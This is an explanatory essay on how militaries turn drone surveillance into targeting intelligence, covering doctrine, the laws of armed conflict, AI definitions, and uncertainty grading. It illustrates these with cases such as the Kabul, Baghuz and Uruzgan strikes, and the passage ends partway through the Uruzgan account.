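# How militaries define intelligence for drone targeting, and whether machines can take over the judgement

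## How a drone strike is decided, and the two meanings of "intelligence"

A drone is an aircraft with nobody on board. Some carry missiles or bombs, and a drone strike is an attack with one of these weapons. The crew sit on the ground, often in another country, and control the aircraft over a satellite link. People now also use "drone" for small expendable aircraft that carry a warhead and blow up with it. *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017), a UK Ministry of Defence manual of doctrine (official guidance on how a force should operate), did not count these as unmanned aircraft because nobody expects to recover them.

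Militaries use large drones mostly for surveillance. The Royal Air Force has flown the Reaper, its main armed drone, since 2007, and the UK Ministry of Defence says the fleet has logged more than 140,000 operational flying hours and 1,500 weapon releases, or about one release for every 93 hours in the air. In 2017 the ministry estimated that over 80% of Reaper missions had been for surveillance and reconnaissance.

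Drone surveillance contributes to what armed forces call intelligence, which is information that someone has collected, processed, evaluated and interpreted to answer a commander's question. Software now does part of that work, and some drones can complete an attack with no operator in control. Whether machines can take over the judgement depends on what the judgement consists of, which is easiest to see by following one strike from beginning to end.

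### From a commander's question to a strike

Armed forces call the whole sequence the targeting process. The US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* defines targeting as selecting and prioritizing targets and matching the right response to each. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff teach it as a cycle of six phases: end state and commander's objectives; target development and prioritization; capabilities analysis; the commander's decision and force assignment; mission planning and force execution; and assessment.

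In a hypothetical case, rockets keep landing on a town, and the commander of the force nearby wants to know where the launchers are. The commander's intelligence and operations staffs start by turning that question into a list of things to look for. Every headquarters wants more surveillance than it can get, so in the American system the commander of the whole theatre decides which requests come first.

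Then a pilot and a sensor operator fly a drone over the area and point its cameras. They can do this from far away. The British manual describes a crew linked by fibre-optic cable to a satellite station in Germany, which connects by satellite to a Reaper that took off from a Mediterranean base and is flying over the Middle East. Other collectors work on the same question with satellites, radar and intercepted signals.

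Analysts at ground stations and air operations centres review the video and combine it with other reports. Suppose the video shows trucks and the roof of a farm building, and the analysts infer that the building hides two launchers. The Air Force distinguishes a target's physical characteristics, which sensors can detect, from its functional ones, meaning what the target does and how much it matters to the enemy. People can rarely observe function directly, and the Air Force concedes that working it out may take "speculation and much deductive and inductive reasoning".

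Next, targeteers, staff specially trained to analyse targets and ways to affect them, propose the building as a target. They must link it to one of the commander's objectives, because under Air Force doctrine a potential target matters only to the extent that it enables something the enemy does.

The proposal then goes to review. The United States described its procedure in a reservation to NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021), made because NATO wanted a gender adviser to review targets as well and the United States declined. Under that procedure, intelligence staff, operations staff and a legal adviser all check that the target serves a military objective and that attacking it would be lawful. The legal adviser also interprets the rules of engagement, the orders that tell a particular force when it may use weapons.

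Under the process that the United States recommended to its allies, a team in the air operations centre drafts a ranked list of targets, the joint force commander approves it, and planners then assign aircraft and weapons. If the commander expects a strike to cause serious harm to civilians or political trouble, the target is considered "sensitive" and national authorities are notified.

The drone's crew release the weapon. If the building has been on the list for days, this is deliberate targeting, and most of the thinking is done before take-off. If a launcher drives out at dusk and heads for the town, the staff must use dynamic targeting, which is for targets that turn up too late to go into the plan. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018) divide dynamic targeting into find, fix, track, target and engage. People still have to judge what the vehicle is and whether they may attack it, but they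 have much less time. According to the British manual, drone crews can get legal and political advice throughout a flight.

The last step is assessment, in which analysts study the wreckage, usually from the air, and report what the strike achieved. If the rockets keep coming, the commander has a new question, and planners attack again or look elsewhere.

Little in this sequence is specific to drones. A crewed jet or a cruise missile could have hit the same farm building using the same intelligence, and the British ministry tasks the Reaper just as it tasks crewed aircraft. The difference is that a drone can stay over the target for longer. The ministry argued in 2017 that drone crews may be better placed than other aircrew to avoid killing civilians, because they can watch for long periods before they attack. The ministry was defending its own practice. Its argument is plausible in that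 longer observation lets crews see more, but this helps only if people interpret what they see correctly.

### Three legal rules

The lawyer at the review applies what Americans call the law of war and others call the law of armed conflict or international humanitarian law. Three of its rules matter most for targeting.

- Distinction: attackers may aim only at fighters, at civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting, and at military objectives, never at other civilians or civilian objects.
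- Proportionality: they may not attack if they expect harm to civilians that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
- Precautions: they must take constant care to spare civilians, which includes doing everything feasible to check what the target is and calling off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

Each rule depends on what the attackers know or expect beforehand, and most of that comes from intelligence. A mistake by the analysts therefore becomes a mistake in the legal review.

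How sure an analyst must be before calling a building a launcher site is partly a legal question, and allies do not all read the law the same way. NATO's 2021 doctrine says that if there is doubt about whether an object with a normal civilian use, such as a farm building, is helping the enemy fight, the attacker should presume that it is not. The United States rejected this, holding that customary law contains no such presumption and that such a presumption might demand more certainty than combat allows. In July 2023, the Pentagon moved closer to its allies when it rewrote the passage on doubt in its own law of war manual.

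### One word for a product and for a capability

"Intelligence" has meant two quite different things for as long as computers have been around, and discussions of military AI slide between them easily.

In the military sense, intelligence is first of all a product. The US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 2-0, Intelligence* (2023) uses the definition that all American forces share: the product of the "collection, processing, integration, evaluation, analysis, and interpretation" of available information about foreign nations, hostile or potentially hostile forces, and areas of operations. The word also covers the activities that produce it and the organisations that carry them out. The US Army's *Intelligence* (2012) lists three slightly different meanings, "a product, a process, and a function".

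The Air Force distinguishes intelligence from intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR), its term for running the sensors. ISR yields information and data, which people then use to produce intelligence. For example, video of a truck at a farm is information, while an assessment that the truck supplies a rocket crew, with a statement of how far to trust the source, is intelligence. British doctrine divides the work into four steps (direct, collect, process, disseminate) and NATO's version for surveillance divides it into five (task, collect, process, exploit, disseminate), but the idea is the same.

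In "artificial intelligence", the word "intelligence" means an ability. Machine intelligence is roughly the ability of software to do tasks, such as recognition or planning, that people think need human intelligence. An autopilot might count as machine intelligence without contributing to any military assessment, and a scout with binoculars can supply a headquarters with good intelligence without using a computer.

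Official attempts to be more exact than "roughly" have gone badly. In section 238 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2019, the US Congress ordered the Secretary of Defense to define artificial intelligence by 13 August 2019. As the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019) noted, the US government had no official definition at the time. The Pentagon missed the deadline, as Aftergood (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and National Security, and More from CRS*, reported that December. Congress had meanwhile written a stopgap for the purposes of the section itself, known as section 238(g). Stanford Law School counts five definitions in it, and Aspen Digital's *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act* reprints most of the text. In shortened form, artificial intelligence is any of these:

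- a system that works in varying and unpredictable circumstances "without significant human oversight", or that learns from experience and improves with data;
- a system that solves tasks requiring human-like perception, cognition, planning, learning, communication or physical action;
- a system designed to think or act like a human, such as a neural network;
- a set of techniques, machine learning among them, for approximating a cognitive task;
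- a system designed to act rationally, such as a software agent or robot that perceives, plans, reasons and decides in order to reach goals.

The definition in section 238(g) is very broad. It covers a program that only picks out vehicles in drone video as well as a robot that reasons about how to reach a goal. Congress later wrote another definition into the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, and a Senate bill on autonomous weapons in the present US Congress uses the 2020 wording.

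The British defence ministry made the opposite mistake in its 2017 drone manual, which distinguished automated systems from autonomous ones. An automated system follows preset rules, so anyone who knows the rules can predict its output. An autonomous system had to be "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and able to choose a course of action without depending on human oversight. Its overall activity would be predictable, but its individual actions might not be.

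The definition mattered a great deal because the ministry tied these terms to its policy on weapons. It said that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any, and that none yet existed anywhere. That was easy to promise when a weapon had to understand a commander's intent to qualify. Article 36's *The new UK joint doctrine note, definitions of autonomy, and human control*, from a campaign group that works on weapons law, called the definition "narrow and futuristic". The group worried that weapons could fall outside the definition and still strike without meaningful human control. The objection is a good one, because a drone that dives on any radar it detects picks its own target without understanding anyone's intent.

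The definition is no longer in force. A 2018 concept note from the UK Ministry of Defence was already more flexible, according to Article 36's *Shifting definitions* (2018). The ministry later withdrew the manual and replaced it with *UK Air Power* (2022). Its *UK Terminology Supplement to NATOTerm* (2023), the official list of British military terms, has no entry for "autonomous system" or "artificial intelligence". Under the list's rules, an officer who wants a definition should start with the *Concise Oxford English Dictionary*.

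### Three kinds of system

It is more useful to ask what a particular system does and what it leaves to a person. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in *Stop Saying "AI"*. They survey military software from logistics to swarms and find that an objection to one kind of system often doesn't apply to another, so arguments about "AI" in general make no progress. Three kinds of system matter for a drone strike.

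A decision-support system finds, ranks or recommends, while a person makes the formal decision. Armed forces have had such systems since the 1970s. A current example is MetaConstellation, made by the American software company Palantir. It combines data from satellites, radars and other sensors, and its models detect and track objects such as vehicles. Palantir says it also alerts operators when conditions they have set are met.

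A semi-autonomous weapon, once activated, engages only targets that a human operator has selected. For example, a pilot picks out one tank and fires a homing missile, which steers itself to that tank.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. The radar-hunting drone is one example. Its operators choose the area and the type of target, and the machine chooses which radar to hit and when. Watts's *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* to the British Parliament describes such weapons as striking targets that match profiles humans specified in advance. Definitions vary here too. The Senate bill covers a weapon that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further human intervention, and because it says "or", it could include weapons that most people would call semi-autonomous.

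None of these definitions depends on how sophisticated the software is. A simple radar-seeker is an autonomous weapon, while a platform that fuses a dozen data streams is not a weapon. The platform still does much of what the American definition of intelligence lists. It collects little data itself, but it processes and integrates data from other sources, and its makers would say it also analyses them.

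The definition doesn't forbid this, because it lists six activities without saying who or what must perform them. The Army's 2012 manual does call people "the central component" of its intelligence work, but in the foreword, not as a condition of the definition. Targeting doctrine is more explicit about people. The Air Force calls targeting a command function, and the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publications Intelligence Series* says that the commander's judgement is paramount in all situations. So American doctrine assigns the decision to a named human role but leaves open who or what produces the intelligence behind it. In the invented case, the commander approved an attack on a farm building because analysts had concluded that it hid launchers. If software had collected the images, weighed the reports and drawn that conclusion, its output would fit the wording of the definition just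 as well. Would it be intelligence, and could a commander rely on it in the same way?

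## What turns observation into intelligence

Commanders rely on an assessment because of the work that went into it, which American doctrine describes as two conversions. In the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Intelligence* (2013), data is whatever a sensor records. It becomes information once people or machines put it into a readable form, and intelligence when an analyst relates it to other information, considers it in light of past experience and draws a conclusion.

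When a receiver picks up a radar signal, it records the frequency, pulse rate and bandwidth, which are data. A technician or a program compares them with a library of known radars and finds that they match a particular type, which is information. An analyst who knows that the enemy puts this type of radar beside its rocket batteries then produces intelligence by concluding that a battery has probably moved into the valley.

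Naming the radar type is already an inference and can be wrong, so the boundary is less clean than this suggests. The Joint Chiefs of Staff count this step as processing, and in 2013 they noted that machines were doing more and more of the processing of signals. So some of the judgement had passed to software well before today's models existed.

### The steps, and how each can fail

American joint doctrine divides the work into six steps, abbreviated here as direction, collection, processing, analysis, dissemination and feedback. The UK government's *Intelligence, Counter-intelligence and Security Support to Joint Operations* has four, with no separate steps for analysis or feedback.

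The Americans use "processing" to mean making data readable, before any analysis, while the British use it to mean the whole conversion into intelligence, including analysis. An American officer who says that software handles the processing is therefore claiming much less than a British officer who says the same thing.

Direction turns the commander's question into smaller ones that collectors can answer. If the commander asks whether the enemy will attack within 72 hours, the staff might ask where a certain armoured division is and whether ground crews are loading bombs at the forward airfields. If nobody asks about civilians, analysts have little basis for warning of harm to them. Voss (2025), in *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* (IHL is international humanitarian law), writes that commanders' priority questions rarely cover civilian objects, so collectors gather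 less about them. Voss is an intelligence officer in the US Air Force Reserve who has taught law. She cites a RAND Corporation study of Raqqa in Syria, which found that before the 2017 battle for the city, American operations had concentrated on senior terrorist leaders rather than on understanding the civilian environment.

Joint Staff J7's *Intelligence Operations* (2019), which draws on trainers' work with American headquarters, reports that collection often supplies less data than commanders need. Because enemies also try to deceive collectors, the joint manual recommends using several kinds of source so that one report can confirm or contradict another, but this takes sensors away from other questions. Voss notes that American forces often put several collectors on one target in counterterrorism campaigns. She expects that in a large war many requests would go unmet and only the most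 important targets would get several collectors.

In American usage, processing includes translating documents, decrypting signals and taking a first look at images. A bad translation can introduce errors, but problems also arise when time is short. The US Air Force wants its people to send out urgent information about targets and threats immediately, before anyone has fully compared it with all the other sources, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff allow this too. This is sensible if a launcher is about to fire, but an attack on a fleeting target may then rest on what the doctrine would call information rather than intelligence.

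Most of the judgement happens during analysis, which the Air Force divides into four activities. Analysts file each new item with related ones (integration), judge how far to trust it and its source (evaluation), compare it with known facts and existing assumptions (analysis in the narrow sense) and decide what it means (interpretation).

Comparing a report with existing information helps only if that information is correct. In 1999 NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. A committee that reviewed the campaign for the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal found that none of the databases staff used to check the target showed the embassy's correct location.

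Analysts also make mistakes that come from ordinary habits of thought. Voss draws on *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* by Richards Heuer, who worked for the CIA. People tend to either fully accept or fully reject evidence of uncertain accuracy, which leaves them too confident in whatever they accepted. They also tend to forget about missing evidence. Voss adds confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for a first guess and avoid whatever might refute it. According to the research Heuer surveyed, being aware of these habits is not enough to overcome them.

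Some headquarters do too little analysis. The trainers at Joint Staff J7 found that intelligence staffs often struggle to produce assessments at the higher levels of command, so commanders do their own.

Dissemination gets the result to the people who need it. It can come too late, and it can also create false agreement. The Air Force warns of circular reporting, which happens when several agencies retransmit the same information. Suppose a drone crew reports a possible launcher to its headquarters, and an allied headquarters repeats the report without naming its origin. When the repeat reaches the crew's headquarters, it looks like confirmation from a second source, although both reports came from the same crew.

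Feedback should catch such errors, but the same trainers say that headquarters often neglect it. This matters because a staff that never finds out which of its assessments were wrong cannot know how much to trust the next one.

### What each source can and cannot show

Drone crews see their targets mainly on video, which the manuals treat as one kind of imagery. Ordinary cameras give the most detail but cannot see through bad weather. Infrared cameras work at night and can pick up the heat an engine left behind. Radar can make images in any weather.

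Voss lists what images and video leave out. A picture shows a single moment, and the scene may have changed since. It cannot show the inside of a building. Video shows only what the operator points the camera at, so a child just outside the frame doesn't appear on the screen. Poor images leave even simple questions open, such as whether a large vehicle supports a missile unit or is a civilian van. No image can show exactly why people are moving as they are.

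Intercepted communications come closer to revealing people's reasons, because people talk about their plans. But an intercept can establish at most what the speaker believes, and the speaker may be misinformed.

Electronic emissions come from equipment that isn't carrying a conversation, such as a radar. Analysts can use them to identify the equipment and help locate it, but only when it is switched on. The emissions do not show who is standing next to it.

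Physical signatures are measurable traits of an object or event, such as the flight profile of a cruise missile, the vibration an engine sends through the ground or the radiation from nuclear material. Analysts need many earlier measurements to recognise a signature with confidence. Even a perfect match does not establish what the enemy intends to do with the object.

Human sources can report what cameras can't show, such as people's intentions and the insides of buildings, but they can also lie or repeat gossip. Voss refers readers to the presidential commission on Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction, which examined how American agencies had relied on unverified claims from human sources.

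Open sources are materials that anyone can lawfully obtain, such as news broadcasts and social media. They are good for context, but an enemy can plant false stories in them.

Because each source has different gaps, analysts combine them, a process the manuals call fusion. Voss gives an example. An intercepted emission suggests a military radar. Imagery confirms it, fixes its position and shows civilians nearby. Open sources show that an aid group often hands out food in the area on a certain day of the week. A human source or an intercepted call indicates that the radar will move away from the civilians in a couple of hours. A commander who knows all this has a good reason to wait, and could not have learned it from any one source.

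But sources can agree and still be wrong. In March 2019 American and coalition aircraft supporting the Syrian Democratic Forces, a local militia alliance, bombed a site at Baghuz in Syria and killed between four and 64 civilians, depending on the estimate. The militia had given assurances beforehand that no civilians were there, American special forces on the ground had reported seeing none, and nobody could make out any on the drone video. A later review by a four-star general concluded that the ground commander had relied on inaccurate data through no fault of his own. All three sources had missed the civilians, and the failure to see any had been taken as evidence that none were there.

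Voss writes from experience, and neither she nor the manuals give error rates for these sources. Her reasoning for fusion is persuasive, but it does not show how often another source prevents a mistake.

### How analysts say how sure they are

Analysts express certainty at three levels: about a single report, about the conclusion and about the support for the conclusion.

Analysts grade both the source and the content of each report. The US Air Force says analysts should assess each source's reliability and credibility independently, to avoid bias. NATO forces commonly write the two grades as a letter and a number, so B2 means a usually reliable source and a probably true report. Separate grades matter because a source's usual reliability doesn't determine whether a particular report is true.

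Analysts express their conclusions with words such as "likely". Sherman Kent of the CIA saw long ago that readers understood such words differently, and he tied them to numbers. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023), a paper on machine ethics, reprints his table, in which "almost certain" means 93%, give or take 6 points, "probable" means 75%, give or take 12, and "chances about even" means 50%, give or take 10.

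American agencies now use the probability scale in Intelligence Community Directive 203. Voss points out that "likely" and "probable" start at 55% on this scale, which may surprise commanders. A 60% chance is now "likely", but Kent's table counted it as about even. When a commander hears that a building is "likely" a weapons store, the odds could be only slightly better than even.

Analysts separately state their confidence, meaning how well supported the judgement is. *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (2021) reprints the definitions used by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. High confidence generally means the judgement rests on high-quality information from multiple sources. Moderate confidence means the information is credible and plausible, but not of high enough quality or well enough corroborated to justify high confidence.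 Low confidence means the information is doubtful, fragmentary or poorly corroborated.

How likely something is and how confident an analyst is in that estimate are separate judgements. Someone who has tossed a coin ten thousand times can say with high confidence that the chance of heads is about 50%. A single anonymous tip might make it look 80% likely that a barn holds rockets, but confidence in that estimate would be low because one more report could change it sharply.

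The Joint Chiefs of Staff blurred this in their 2013 manual. They said, sensibly, that confidence depends on the number of key assumptions, the credibility and diversity of the sources and the strength of the argument. But then they printed a chart that pairs each level of confidence with its own words for likelihood:

| Confidence | Support for the judgement | Words that go with it |
|---|---|---|
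| Low | Uncorroborated information, many assumptions, glaring gaps | possible, could, may, might |
| Moderate | Partly corroborated information from good sources, several assumptions, few gaps | likely, unlikely, probable, improbable |
| High | Well-corroborated information from proven sources, minimal assumptions, minor gaps or none | will, will not, almost certainly, highly likely, highly unlikely |

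An analyst who followed the chart would struggle to describe the coin. Voss says analysts sometimes mix up the two scales, which is to be expected if their manual mixed them up too. The Pentagon acknowledged in 2022 that its operations and intelligence staffs used different standards for words about certainty, and said it would standardize them.

Directive 203 sets nine standards, which require analysts, among other things, to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainties, separate information from assumptions and consider alternatives. In the defence act for 2023, Congress ordered yearly training in these standards for five years. Voss takes this to mean that people had not been applying them well enough.

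A model's confidence score is a number it computes from an image. Suppose a program finds a vehicle in drone video and labels it "rocket launcher" with a score of 0.93. That score can be read as a 93% likelihood only if tests on images like those from the current war show that 93% of vehicles given that label and score are launchers.

The score also doesn't measure analytic confidence. If an analyst learns that the enemy has started to build decoy launchers, she should lower her confidence in every sighting. The model will still give the same image 0.93 unless somebody changes the model or gives it that information. The score doesn't come with a list of assumptions or alternative explanations either.

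Human judgements differ in kind from a model's score. The Director's office states that, unless it says otherwise, the agencies' judgements do not come from statistical analysis. An analyst's "likely" may be badly calibrated too, and it is harder to test than a score because analysts make fewer such judgements and follow up on them less often. It seems most sensible to treat a model's score as one more report and to grade it by the model's record on similar images.

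### How sure the law requires an attacker to be

Voss summarises the legal standard as a reasonable level of certainty that the target is a military objective. The law attaches no percentage to "reasonable". In guidance published in 2009, the International Committee of the Red Cross said that the standard must reflect the certainty that people can reasonably achieve in the circumstances, rather than the strict standard of a criminal trial. Experts who met to discuss how to judge commanders' decisions on proportionality did not agree on one formula, but every suggestion included "reasonable", "honest" or both.

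A commander might honestly believe something that no competent officer would have believed. The British law of war manual of 2004 calls for effort as well as honesty. If a commander makes reasonable efforts to gather intelligence, reviews it and concludes in good faith that a target is military, the attack does not automatically break the rule of distinction if the target turns out to be civilian.

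The US *Law of War Manual* uses a "good faith" standard, and lawyers disagree about what it means. Voss has argued elsewhere that the decision must also be reasonable, because the same passage requires professional judgement and discusses what is reasonable in the circumstances. Others say the text could be read as wholly subjective. Voss's reading fits the passage better, because the discussion of reasonableness would be pointless if sincerity were enough.

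Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that the United States has not joined, requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian when in doubt. It has a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilians, such as houses and schools. Under the Pentagon's manual, as revised in July 2023, commanders are to presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives.

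This establishes the presumption a commander must start from, but not how much information is enough to overturn it. A commander who attacks on thin evidence can still say that the available information pointed to a military objective, and the dispute would then be about whether it was reasonable to rely on that information. Voss argued in 2023 that the change would have limited impact.

The 1987 Red Cross commentary on the Protocol has the most demanding language. It accepts that commanders cannot know every target personally and must depend on what others tell them, but says that this does not reduce their responsibility. In cases of doubt, "even if there is only slight doubt", commanders must call for additional information and, if need be, order further reconnaissance. They must also check seriously that the information is accurate.

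Slight doubt does not forbid an attack, since that would rule out nearly every attack in wartime. The commentary covers when to keep looking, and reasonable certainty is the standard a commander must meet before striking. A commander can be reasonably certain and still have a duty to send the drone round again, if that is feasible. The United States is not bound by the Protocol's rule on verifying targets, but it accepts a customary duty to take feasible precautions to verify them.

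Voss suggests that commanders who want to check further can ask for a different type of source, work out what else the target could be, and look for evidence that would rule out those possibilities. They can also re-examine old approvals, because a building that soldiers used last month may have families in it now.

Confident language does not turn observation into intelligence. On 29 August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The team running the strike had told the officer who approved it that they were "beyond reasonably certain" that the aid worker's car was the one they were tracking. That phrase is not on any analytic scale. The Air Force inspector general later blamed confirmation bias, among other things.

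As well as certainty about the target, the lawyers need an estimate of how many civilians an attack would harm, so that they can apply the rule of proportionality. Analysts in American and NATO forces make this estimate using a method with five levels of increasing refinement, which takes account of the weapon, the target and its surroundings. When they do not know who is inside a building, they use tables of how many people such buildings usually hold. If they have mistaken a house for part of a military compound, the estimate leaves out the people inside. The method also excludes indirect harm further away, for example to hospital patients who lose electricity after an attack on a power plant.

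### One vehicle, three sources

In the earlier example of the commander whose town is under rocket fire, a drone's camera finds a long vehicle under a tarpaulin beside a farmhouse. The image is poor, and the vehicle could be a launcher or a grain lorry. At this point an honest analyst would report, with low confidence, that the vehicle is possibly a launcher.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose one in five such vehicles in the district is a launcher, so the odds are 1 to 4, a probability of 20%.

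A second source now picks up a radar signal from somewhere within 400 metres of the farm, and the signal matches a radar that enemy rocket units use. Suppose such a signal is six times as likely to turn up near a launcher as near a lorry. Multiplying the odds by six gives 6 to 4, or 60%. Under the American directive, the vehicle is now "likely" a launcher. But confidence is still fairly low, because the radar might belong to something else nearby.

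The third source is a farmworker who has been right before. He says he saw men loading rockets at the farm and that a family sleeps in the house. He could be mistaken about which farm it was or what was in the crates, so suppose his report is only twice as likely if the vehicle is a launcher as if it isn't. That makes the odds 12 to 4, a probability of 75%.

The word is still "likely", but more of the evidence now fits together, and the confidence can rise to moderate. A report that met the American standards might read like this:

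> We assess that the vehicle is likely a rocket launcher. We have moderate confidence in this judgement, which rests on poor-quality video, a radar signal from the area and a report from a previously reliable source. We assume that the radar supports this vehicle. It may instead support another unit nearby, and the vehicle may be a lorry. The source reports that a family sleeps in the farmhouse, but we have not seen inside it.

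The multiplication works only if the sources are independent. If the farmworker was repeating a rumour that began with the drone crew's report, his story adds no evidence and the figure stays at 60%. Analysts seldom have numbers like these, but they still have to judge whether the reports are independent.

The report does not authorise the commander to fire. On these numbers, there is still a 25% chance that the vehicle is a lorry, and the law does not specify whether 75% counts as reasonable certainty. The farmworker has also made the decision harder, because a strike that destroys the launcher might kill the family.

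More than slight doubt remains, so the commander should look for more information if there is time. The drone could stay until somebody pulls off the tarpaulin or the vehicle drives away from the house. If rockets are about to hit the town, the commander may have to decide with the information already available. Otherwise, the crew will probably spend most of the time watching people walk around a farmyard and trying to work out what they are doing.

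## How conduct seen from the air is read as a threat

When a drone crew watching a farmyard report a threat, they have made several judgements at once. They have recognised an object, such as a rifle in a man's hand. They have judged the man's status or identity, since he could be a particular commander, an unnamed fighter or a farmer who owns a rifle. They have also inferred what he intends to do and predicted what will happen if nobody attacks him.

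A good camera can often show what the object is, but it helps much less in judging the man's status, which depends on his past and his ties to other people, or his intention, which nobody can see. The prediction that he will attack is especially hard to check, because if a strike kills him, nobody will find out whether he would have attacked.

### Grounds for attacking a person

The law of armed conflict has no general category of "threat". Attackers usually rely on one of three specific grounds, each of which requires different evidence.

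An attacker may strike a member of an enemy armed group at any time, even while the member is asleep, so the attacker has to establish whether a person belongs to the group. The Red Cross guidance of 2009 limits membership to people whose continuing job in the group is to fight. The United States defines membership more broadly, so someone who only carries letters for the group's leaders could count as a member under the US view but not under the guidance.

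A civilian who takes a direct part in hostilities, for example by planting a mine, loses protection from attack only while doing so. The attacker therefore has to know what the person is doing, and the person's name matters little.

The concepts of hostile act and hostile intent come from rules of engagement and are based on self-defence. Soldiers may shoot back at someone who attacks them, and American rules also let them shoot first at someone who poses an imminent threat of force. They don't need to know who the person is, but to find hostile intent they have to infer the person's purpose and predict an attack.

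### Pattern of life and signature strikes

Long surveillance lets analysts build a pattern of life, a record of the routine of a person or place. They note when a man leaves home, whom he visits and which phone travels with him. The record can help protect civilians, for instance by showing when a street fills with schoolchildren, but analysts can also use it as evidence against the man.

E-International Relations' *Death by Data*, a chapter critical of American drone policy, distinguishes two types of strike that President Obama authorised in Pakistan and Yemen. Personality strikes target a known individual, while signature strikes target people whose identity is unknown but whose behaviour the attackers consider suspicious. One official told the *New York Times* of a joke that the CIA suspects a terrorist training camp when it "sees three guys doing jumping jacks". Obama signalled in May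 2013 that he would phase out signature strikes, but President Trump reportedly brought them back within months of taking office.

That same month, Obama defended drone strikes in general in a speech that *Targeting Legality* (Holder, Minor and Mair, 2018) quotes at length. He argued that the strikes had killed skilled commanders, trainers and bomb makers, disrupted plots and saved lives, and that the United States was fighting a just war in self-defence. Senior officers also told the Los Angeles Times that drones had vastly improved their ability to tell friend from foe (*Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan*).

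There is a good argument for signature strikes. Soldiers have always attacked enemies whose names they did not know, and the law has never required them to know. A uniform is a kind of signature, and when fighters don't wear one, their conduct may be the best evidence available. A drone crew who watch for hours may have more of that evidence than a soldier who has seconds to decide.

How far this argument applies depends on the signature. Men who load a mortar and aim it at a base can be attacked for that conduct because they are fighting. But people who aren't militants also travel together with rifles or visit houses that militants visit, so an attack based on such behaviour relies on a guess that the men belong to a militant group. The reliability of that guess depends on what proportion of people who behave this way are militants. If American officials had figures for this, they kept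 them secret.

Phones made this kind of guess possible on a much larger scale. Metadata are the records of which phone contacted which, when and from where, without the content of the calls. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, said in 2014 that the United States kills "people based on metadata". A drone operator quoted in an E-International Relations chapter said "we're targeting a cell phone", in the hope that the right person was holding it. According to a leaked 2013 military document cited in the same chapter, signals intelligence made up more than half of the intelligence on targets in places such as Yemen, and foreign governments with their own aims often supplied it.

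On 29 August 2012, a drone strike in the Yemeni village of Khashamir killed five men. One was Salem bin Ali Jaber, an imam who had preached against al-Qaeda a few days earlier. Three of the others were young men who had come to the village asking to speak to him. He met them outside the mosque and brought his relative Waleed, a policeman, for protection. The chapter calls this a likely signature strike, but the family never learned why it happened. Video of the five men talking could not have shown that one of them was an opponent of al-Qaeda.

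The most useful legal criticism, made in Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones*, is that heavy reliance on metadata may quietly replace participation with association as the test for targeting. Direct participation depends on what a person does, while metadata mostly reveal whom a person knows and how his behaviour compares with other people's. The article adds that civilians can no longer tell which ordinary acts, such as lending someone a phone or travelling to a particular city, put them in danger. It also raises the concern that governments spend far more on finding targets than on verifying who is a civilian.

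Nobody outside the American government can say how often signature strikes killed the wrong people, and officials may not know either. The Obama administration estimated that strikes outside conventional battlefields killed between 64 and 117 non-combatants over almost eight years. Independent estimates ranged from 207, which excludes Somalia, to 801. Just Security cites records in which officials classified most of the people killed as "unknown".

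### The Uruzgan strike of February 2010

A mistaken attack in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, on 21 February 2010 left an unusually full record of how people interpret conduct as a threat. The US military investigated the attack, and the Los Angeles Times obtained the crew's radio and cockpit conversations under the Freedom of Information Act for *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (2011). The geographer Derek Gregory used the investigation's files, including its interviews, to write a detailed reconstruction, *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, on his blog Geographical Imaginations.

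An American special forces team and Afghan troops had flown in by night to search the village of Khod. Intercepted radio conversations suggested that insurgents were gathering to attack them. Some kilometres away, two SUVs and a pickup truck were carrying more than 30 civilians along a dirt road, and a Predator drone crew in Nevada was following them.

Analysts in Florida, whom the military called screeners, watched the same video. HuffPost's *Kill Chain* describes how one analyst watched while another typed conclusions, which went by chat to a coordinator on the drone crew. The pilot then radioed an air controller with the troops in Khod, and the controller told the ground commander, an Army captain. The captain could not see the vehicles, so what the analysts noticed reached him only through several other people.

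Shortly after 05:30, the controller explained that he could not call in an attack without positive identification, the American military's term for the certainty its rules require before it treats something as a lawful target. In the exchange that Holder and colleagues analyse, positive identification depended largely on finding weapons. The camera operator and the pilot both thought they saw a man with a rifle, and the analysts reported a possible weapon on a "MAM", a military-age male.

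The crew, who until then had mostly said "individuals", "passengers" and "guys", now said "MAMs", short for "military-aged males". The phrase describes age and sex, which are not grounds for attacking anyone, but it sounds like a military status. The controller later told investigators that it could include a boy of 13.

At 05:36 the analysts reported at least one child near an SUV, and two minutes later they reported two. The camera operator doubted that children would be out at that hour. The pilot complained that the analysts were quick to report children and slow to report rifles. He radioed the controller that there was a "possible rifle" and "two possible children", and later explained that the crew said "possible" whenever they were unsure of an analyst's call. The habit was reasonable, but the captain could not tell from the message that the analysts had reported the children without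 saying "possible".

At 05:40 the analysts saw a man help a child into an SUV. The crew, who were watching the pickup, thought they saw a scuffle and reported "potential use of human shields" over the radio without asking the analysts.

About two hours later, at 07:38 according to Salon's *How the U.S. kills civilians in Afghanistan* (2011), the pilot passed on a new count of 21 military-aged males (MAMs), no females and two possible children. The controller asked whether the children were teenagers or toddlers. The crew said early teens, and after another message from the analysts the pilot reported only one adolescent. The controller replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous. The analysts had missed the women, and they too had helped make the labels sound more threatening.

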